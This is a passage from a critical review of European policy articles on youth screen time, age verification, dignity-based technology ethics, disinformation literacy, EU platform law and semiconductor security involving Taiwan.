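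Sismondini describes a correlation in his abstract but concludes that overuse of digital media has "contributed to record levels of youth anxiety, depression and fatigue". He offers no evidence that the relationship is causal. Lockdowns closed schools, separated friends and put many young people out of work, any of which could raise both screen time and depression. Unhappy people may also spend more time online. The fall in risk once lockdowns eased fits these explanations at least as well as his.

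Other research suggests that the effect exists but is small. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. That too is a correlation, and a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few. In a 2018 experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' well-being improved slightly. Sismondini's reference list includes a Stanford Medicine news item headed "Age that kids acquire mobile phones not linked to well-being", but he never discusses it.

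### The right to disconnect and age checks

The right to disconnect lets employees ignore work messages outside working hours without fear of reprisal. France has required larger companies to negotiate policies on it since 2017, and Belgium gave the right to 65,000 civil servants in 2022. Spain, Italy and Ireland have their own versions. The European Parliament asked for an EU-wide directive in January 2021, but the Commission had not proposed one when Sismondini wrote.

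This remedy doesn't fit his problem very well, because the screen time in his figures is mostly leisure and 15-year-olds don't have managers. The right may do young employees some good. He cites research in which companies with such policies report better morale, although those companies may have treated their staff better to begin with. He concedes that the right could change little unless workplace culture changes too.

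Age checks address the problem more directly. The DSA requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect them, but does not prescribe a method. In European View, Sismondini finds a flaw in each option. Children can lie about their date of birth. Uploading an identity card works better, but adults must also hand over personal data, and people without documents lose access. Software that estimates age from a face is often inaccurate and biased, a problem Mišić also discusses.

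He describes the Commission's guidelines on minors as a draft, although his reference list includes the final version of July 2025. The Commission presented that version alongside a prototype app that eases the dilemma. A user proves their age to the app once, and the app confirms to a website only that the user is old enough, without sharing a name or date of birth. This protects privacy fairly well but does not prevent evasion. When Britain began to require age checks for pornography that month, apps that disguise a user's location topped the download charts.

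The debate has since moved from how to check users' ages to whether to raise the minimum age. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 on social media, with parents able to give consent from 13. A higher minimum age makes the privacy question more pressing, since it only works if platforms check everyone's age.

### Dignity and the social market economy

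Sismondini writes that Christian Democrats judge any innovation by how it affects human flourishing. An app should respect its users' autonomy, privacy and mental well-being, and should not exploit their psychological weaknesses for profit. He therefore supports the right to disconnect, oversight of AI and data laws built on "informational self-determination", a German idea that ties privacy to dignity. He wants Europe to temper "digital liberalism" as the social market economy tempered the free market after 1945.

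The parallel is attractive but thin. Post-war West Germany relied on particular institutions, including a strong cartel law, social insurance and workers' seats on company boards. Sismondini mostly asks for "balance" and responsible design. He does not mention the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms and is probably the EU's nearest equivalent to a digital cartel law. He also counts burnout among the "externalities" of technology. In economics, an externality is a harm to somebody outside the transaction, such as smoke from a factory. Burnout harms the user, so he needs a further argument for why the state should protect people from their own choices. He does not give one, though he could have argued that apps that exploit weak self-control leave people using them more than they want to.

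Mišić, Boni and Sismondini would probably agree that telling a teenager "this is a machine" does not settle whether an AI companion is good for her, but they would disagree about what does. Mišić would watch how people live with the app and expect the ethical standard to change. Boni would want to know whether the developer had assessed the risks early and whether users had a say. For Sismondini, dignity is a fixed standard, so an app that makes money from loneliness is wrong even if a whole generation comes to like it. His position gives a firmer answer, but it depends on agreement about what dignity requires, and people who value dignity equally can disagree about whether a lonely person should have such an app.

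### The encyclical

Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* came out in May 2026, two months after the journal's spring issue. The Martens Centre lists no article on AI ethics in that issue, and its responses to *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared elsewhere. Reho's *Between Babel and Power Politics* (2026) is mainly about international order, while Peter Hefele's blog post for the Centre, *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deals more directly with the technology.

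Hefele argues that AI tends to centralise power because it needs huge amounts of money, data and computing infrastructure. It also deals with each person directly, bypassing the families, schools, churches, associations and local media in which people learn to judge and take part. Sismondini gives a small example of the opposite, the Offline Club, a Dutch venture whose members hand in their phones at the door and play board games or talk.

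The encyclical also conflicts with Mišić, at least on the surface. In a passage quoted in the Institute for Social Concerns' *Institute faculty and staff reflect on Pope Leo’s first encyclical, Magnifica humanitas*, Leo warns against a pragmatism "content with what appears useful or effective". He means indifference to truth, which she does not defend. Still, a Church that holds human dignity to be permanent could hardly accept that technology may change what our basic values mean.

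Hefele's firmest recommendation is that people must not delegate judgement in matters of dignity, responsibility and democratic participation. Read strictly, that would rule out many uses of AI in medicine. If a machine reads scans more accurately than a doctor, a patient does not obviously lose any dignity by having the machine read theirs. Hefele does not list the decisions he has in mind, whereas the AI Act's annex, despite its faults, lists the uses it treats as high-risk.

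## Disinformation, online platforms and technology rivalry

Giulia Maria Galli, who works in the European Commission's Secretariat-General, wants to strengthen people's own judgement. In *Know thyself to know the truth*, Galli (2025) argues that neither laws nor ordinary digital literacy courses will stop disinformation while many people struggle to understand a text or notice how it affects their feelings.

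### AI and the two reactions to disinformation

Galli defines disinformation as false content spread to deceive, misinformation as content that is false for whatever reason, and malinformation as true content shared to cause harm, such as a leaked medical record. A false claim can change category as different people share it. She writes in European View that during the pandemic a campaign in Pakistan claimed that drinking pure alcohol or hydrogen peroxide would kill the virus, and that people who believed it passed it on to help others. The best-documented mass poisoning of this kind happened in Iran, where hundreds of people died from methanol.

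In her history of the problem, states ran the propaganda of the twentieth century. Social media then spread falsehoods faster than anyone could check them, and since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 almost anyone can produce them. AI matters in this account mainly because it makes fakes easier to make and more convincing. Recommendation algorithms, which also worried Lilkov, then promote whatever stirs emotion.

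Her main figure, taken from the consultancy Deloitte, is that deepfakes on social media grew by 550 per cent between 2019 and 2023. But it matches a 2023 count by the company Home Security Heroes, which classed 98 per cent of the deepfake videos it found as pornography. Pornographic deepfakes do serious harm, mostly to women, but the figure is poor evidence of a large number of political deepfakes.

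Galli's most useful point is that disinformation can harm people in two opposite ways. It can lead some to believe whatever suits their side, and others to stop trusting any source, even the good ones, because they have learned that fakes are everywhere. She thinks policymakers underrate the second danger and that some campaigns against disinformation make it worse.

She is less convincing on where polarisation begins. She cites a study that mapped 180 million American voters and found that Republicans and Democrats live apart even within neighbourhoods. From this she infers that online echo chambers may come from life offline, but the study measured where people live, not what they read or whom they talk to.

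### Three kinds of literacy

*Foundational literacy* is the ability to understand, evaluate and use any message, honest or not. Galli proposes teaching it through school courses in etymology, linguistics and translation. Galli expects etymology to make pupils more precise about words and linguistics to help them notice manipulation. Translation should teach them that every retelling loses something, so that they look for more than one account of an event.

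*Psychological literacy* means applying psychology to real problems, including one's own thinking. A reader who knows that repetition makes a claim feel true can be more careful with a slogan she has heard ten times. *Emotional literacy* is the ability to recognise, name and manage feelings, so that a person does not believe or share claims out of fear or anger.

A Slovak case, which Galli does not discuss, shows how far this could help. Two days before the September 2023 election, an audio clip spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to plan electoral fraud with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The three literacies might have made a voter more careful with the clip, though none would have told her whether the voice was Šimečka's. With emotional literacy, she might have noticed her anger and waited before forwarding it.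 With psychological literacy, she might have remembered that people trust a message more when it comes from a friend, and with foundational literacy, she might have looked for a second source.

That would require somebody to check the recording. Galli mentions software that would run on a user's device, flag suspect media and suggest ways to verify it. She treats it as a supplement to education, but it is probably more important than education against a good voice clone. Detection software also makes mistakes, and wrongly flagging a real recording with high confidence would feed the cynicism she fears.

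In her case for linguistics, Galli writes that AI cannot connect words to physical reality, which often makes its messages feel inhuman, and that readers who understand this could detect them. But when Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people in 2023 to tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones, the participants did little better than chance, and language models have improved a great deal since. Galli also credits Ferdinand de Saussure with a three-part theory of the sign that includes the object in the world, but Saussure's sign has only two parts, the sound pattern and the concept.

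Her proposal responds to a real reading problem. In the OECD's PISA tests, the share of 15-year-olds in the EU who could not read at a basic level rose from 22.5 per cent in 2018 to 26.2 per cent in 2022. But she cites no trial in which lessons in etymology, linguistics or translation made anyone better at spotting falsehoods. She takes Finland as her model, where pupils study propaganda and misleading statistics and make their own media for classmates to review. Finland also has well-trained teachers and high trust in institutions, so it is hard to know how much the media lessons contribute.

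### Does training work, and for how long?

Galli bases her claim that training can backfire on two online games from the University of Cambridge, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which "inoculate" players by exposing them to a weak dose of manipulation. She reports that players flagged more of both fake and real news as fake, so they became more cynical but no better at telling the two apart.

Her source is a *Financial Times* column, but published research supports her. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments with the games and found the same pattern. The finding may not apply to every version, since discernment improved when Johannes Leder and colleagues added exercises in 2024 that told players which answers they had got right.

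Other kinds of training work better than Galli's account suggests. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed Americans a short list of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The gap between how accurate people rated mainstream and false headlines widened by about 26 per cent, and part of the effect remained some weeks later. The tips also slightly reduced trust in mainstream headlines, the side effect Galli describes, but this effect was smaller than the benefit. In a 2022 field test on YouTube, short videos about manipulation techniques raised the share of correct answers by about five percentage points among viewers questioned within a day.

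Most of these effects fade. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found in 2021 that the benefit of *Bad News* lasted three months if researchers kept testing the players, but largely disappeared within two months if they did not. In a larger set of experiments published in 2025, the effects of texts and videos could last about a month, those of games faded sooner, and reminders made the effects last longer.

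Two experiments in the Indian state of Bihar suggest that longer teaching works better than a single session. Sumitra Badrinathan gave adults one hour of training before the 2019 election and found no overall improvement two weeks later. She and three colleagues later tested a course of several classroom sessions with more than 13,000 teenagers. The pupils became better at judging information and kept that gain four months later, and their parents improved as well. These results support Galli's preference for schools over one-off campaigns.

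It does not support her choice of subjects, because the course taught pupils about misinformation directly. Close reading can even mislead. When Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers, many of the historians and students studied a website carefully and were deceived by its polished look. The fact-checkers left the page almost at once to find out who was behind it. American high-school students later learned this habit in six lessons.

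Cameron Martel and colleagues found in 2020 that people who relied on emotion believed more fake news, which fits Galli's case for emotional literacy. Galli also expects biases to be "more easily defeated" once people recognise them, but this is only partly true. In a 2017 experiment by Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg, a warning about the effect of repetition reduced it but did not remove it.

She also presents the "worldview backfire effect" as an established bias, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no such effect. Fact-checkers therefore have less reason to hold back corrections than her article implies.

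### Foreign states, platforms or citizens

Other contributors to the journal have emphasised different causes. Judging by its title, Jakub Janda's 2018 paper "How to boost the Western response to Russian hostile influence operations" treats a foreign state as the source of the problem. In 2021 Eline Chivot attributed much of it to the platforms. In 2023 Syrovátka, Hořejš and Komasová addressed the prior question of how to measure whether disinformation changes an election at all. In the 2025 issue Dzurinda blamed demagogues, while Galli focused mainly on citizens.

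Outside the journal, a June 2024 policy brief from the Martens Centre blamed the platforms' reach and engagement-driven algorithms and called for "rigorous regulation". *Beyond Fact-Checking*, an article from Media and Learning, is closer to Galli's view and treats disinformation as a problem of trust, literacy and civic engagement as well as harmful content.

Galli is right that law has limits here. The AI Act requires companies to add machine-readable marks to the output of their generative systems, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. A hostile intelligence service will ignore both duties. But her conclusion that literacy is "the only way" to tackle the problem goes too far, because platforms can reduce the reach of a fake without relying on users' literacy.

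As a short-term measure, Galli wants influencers to follow clear standards and check their messages. She cites a Danish market survey in which 52 per cent of Gen Z respondents had bought something an influencer recommended, which is weak evidence about political belief. Stergios Fotopoulos gives better figures in an October 2026 post for the Martens Centre. He reports that about a third of people worldwide get news from individual creators, though most also use traditional media. He wants the EU institutions to check the commercial ties, content and political ambitions of creators they work with. Galli's standards are voluntary as she describes them, so the influencers who followed them would mostly be those who are already careful.

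### Rules and power in the 2021 issue

*The new EU rulebook for online platforms* (Chivot, 2021) supports the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which were both drafts at the time. Chivot argues that platforms earn money from attention, and that content that provokes fear and anger attracts it. She adds that a few large companies control access to customers and can rank their own products first. Her address at the time was the EPP's headquarters, and she closes by promising the party's help in passing the two laws.

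Most of Chivot's advice concerns the rules' side effects. Small platforms lack the moderators and software to remove illegal posts within a strict deadline, so they may delete lawful ones to be safe. Too much red tape would hurt the European firms that the rules are meant to help. The final DSA partly addresses these concerns by exempting small companies from many duties. Chivot also expected it to limit platforms' exemption from liability for what users post, but the law largely kept that exemption and added duties of care.

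She doubts that rules alone can make Europe competitive. She counts 74 of the world's 100 most valuable technology companies in the United States, 8 in Europe and 6 in China. She wants a real digital single market, more venture capital and better digital skills, without protectionism. The Commission has since begun to enforce both laws. In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, and X €120 million under the DSA.

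Iva Tasheva's article in the Martens Centre's 2021 issue covers cybersecurity after COVID-19, including lessons learned and recommendations for policymakers. The EU has since extended cybersecurity requirements to many more sectors through the NIS2 Directive of 2022, and to most connected products through the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024.

Jan Czarnocki (2021) calls the Union-wide effort to protect fundamental rights by regulating technology "EU digital constitutionalism". It has influence abroad through the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies adopt EU rules to keep access to the European market. Czarnocki asks whether this can last while Europe's global influence wanes and its economy needs growth. He recommends closer attention to proportionality, the legal principle that a measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary and have benefits that outweigh its burdens. More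 proportionate rules, he argues, would open the way to an accord with the United States on the basic principles of the digital space.

The principle is sensible, but it only identifies what a legislator should weigh, not how much weight each consideration should get. Czarnocki himself, in *Between Rights, Interests, and Risk* (2024), describes the new digital laws as complex and indeterminate because they protect both rights and economic interests. *Standing up for the European Digital Constitution*, in the *Common Market Law Review*, treats the rules as an asset for liberal democracy and disputes that they hold back innovation. The accord between the EU and the United States has not come about. In August 2025 they promised only to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and that December the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner and one of the DSA's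 main architects.

Raluca Csernatoni argued in *The Technology Challenge In The Transatlantic Relationship* (2021) that technology could either revive a troubled partnership or deepen its rifts. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council had just held its first meeting, which many in Brussels took as a sign of a renewed relationship, according to the Martens Centre's *The EU-US Trade & Technology Council* (2021). In March 2026, however, *European View* published an article that referred to "a deep crisis in transatlantic trust".

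### Chips, Taiwan and AI

*Chips and chokepoints* (Ferenczy, 2026) argues that Europe cannot separate its own security from that of the Indo-Pacific. Its author, Zsuzsa Anna Ferenczy, is a visiting fellow at the Martens Centre who lived in Taiwan from 2020 to 2025. China helps Russia sustain its war in Ukraine, claims Taiwan as its territory and regularly holds military exercises around the island. Ferenczy writes that Taiwan makes around 60 per cent of the world's semiconductors and over 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The 60 per cent figure is closer to Taiwan's share of contract manufacturing, in which a factory makes chips that other companies designed, than to its share of all chips.

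The dependence is mutual, because the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits. About $2.45 trillion of goods, more than a fifth of global maritime trade, passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, and China's share was at least $1.3 trillion. A war would therefore hurt China badly too, though Ferenczy warns that nationalism could outweigh that harm.

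Ferenczy's article discusses Japan and the Philippines mostly in terms of defence and shipping. Roughly a third of Japan's imports cross the Strait. The two countries have agreed that each may deploy forces on the other's soil, and in January 2026 they signed a pact to share military supplies. Manila also publishes photographs and videos of Chinese ships harassing its own. The title suggests more coverage of the two countries' role in the chip industry than the article provides. It gives no figures for chips from either country, although Japan supplies essential materials and equipment and the Philippines assembles and tests chips.

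Ferenczy mentions data centres but does not explain what the chips mean for AI. Developers train large models on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of calculations at once. One Nvidia A100, running at a realistic 40 per cent of its top speed, would need about 2,500 years to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, while ten thousand of them would need about three months. Nvidia designs such chips, but TSMC makes most of them. If that supply stopped, existing models would keep running, but companies could not build the next data centres or replace worn-out hardware.

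Governments can also cut off chip supplies deliberately. According to EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025), by the end of President Biden's term the United States had blocked exports to China of chipmaking machines, advanced memory and accelerators such as the A100. The restrictions also covered European technology. Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) lists the politicisation of supply, "particularly for artificial intelligence", among the main dangers and recommends early warning and stockpiles.

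Older chips can also be a weak point. *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (Ferenczy, Fang and Tozzi, 2026) discusses the dispute between the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia and its Chinese owner, which exposed how much European carmakers depend on simple chips from China. Ties with Taiwan help less if the missing part is a cheap component made in China, unless Taiwanese firms also expand production of older chips.

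Ferenczy wants the EU to hold more high-level visits, deepen its dialogues with Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines, and strengthen its own chip industry. Visits and dialogues cost little, but she does not say what they should achieve or how to judge whether they worked. *Shared gains, secure links* (Ergenc, Senczyszyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's existing digital partnerships in Asia as fragmented, which suggests that more meetings may not be enough. Strengthening the chip industry is expensive. According to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), the European Chips Act of 2023 "has underdelivered" on both funding and coordination, and the Commission plans a second one. TSMC's new plant in Dresden will make chips mainly for cars and industry, not the accelerators that train large models.

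Bruegel and the Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* recommends that Europe make itself indispensable instead of self-sufficient. If everyone needs ASML's machines, other governments have a reason to keep allowing chip sales to Europe. This could work against an export ban, because Europe could threaten one of its own. It would help much less in a blockade of Taiwan, because chips made there with ASML's machines could not leave the island. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) urged European policymakers to treat the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz as a warning. Stockpiles would help for a while, but a new factory for advanced chips takes years to build.
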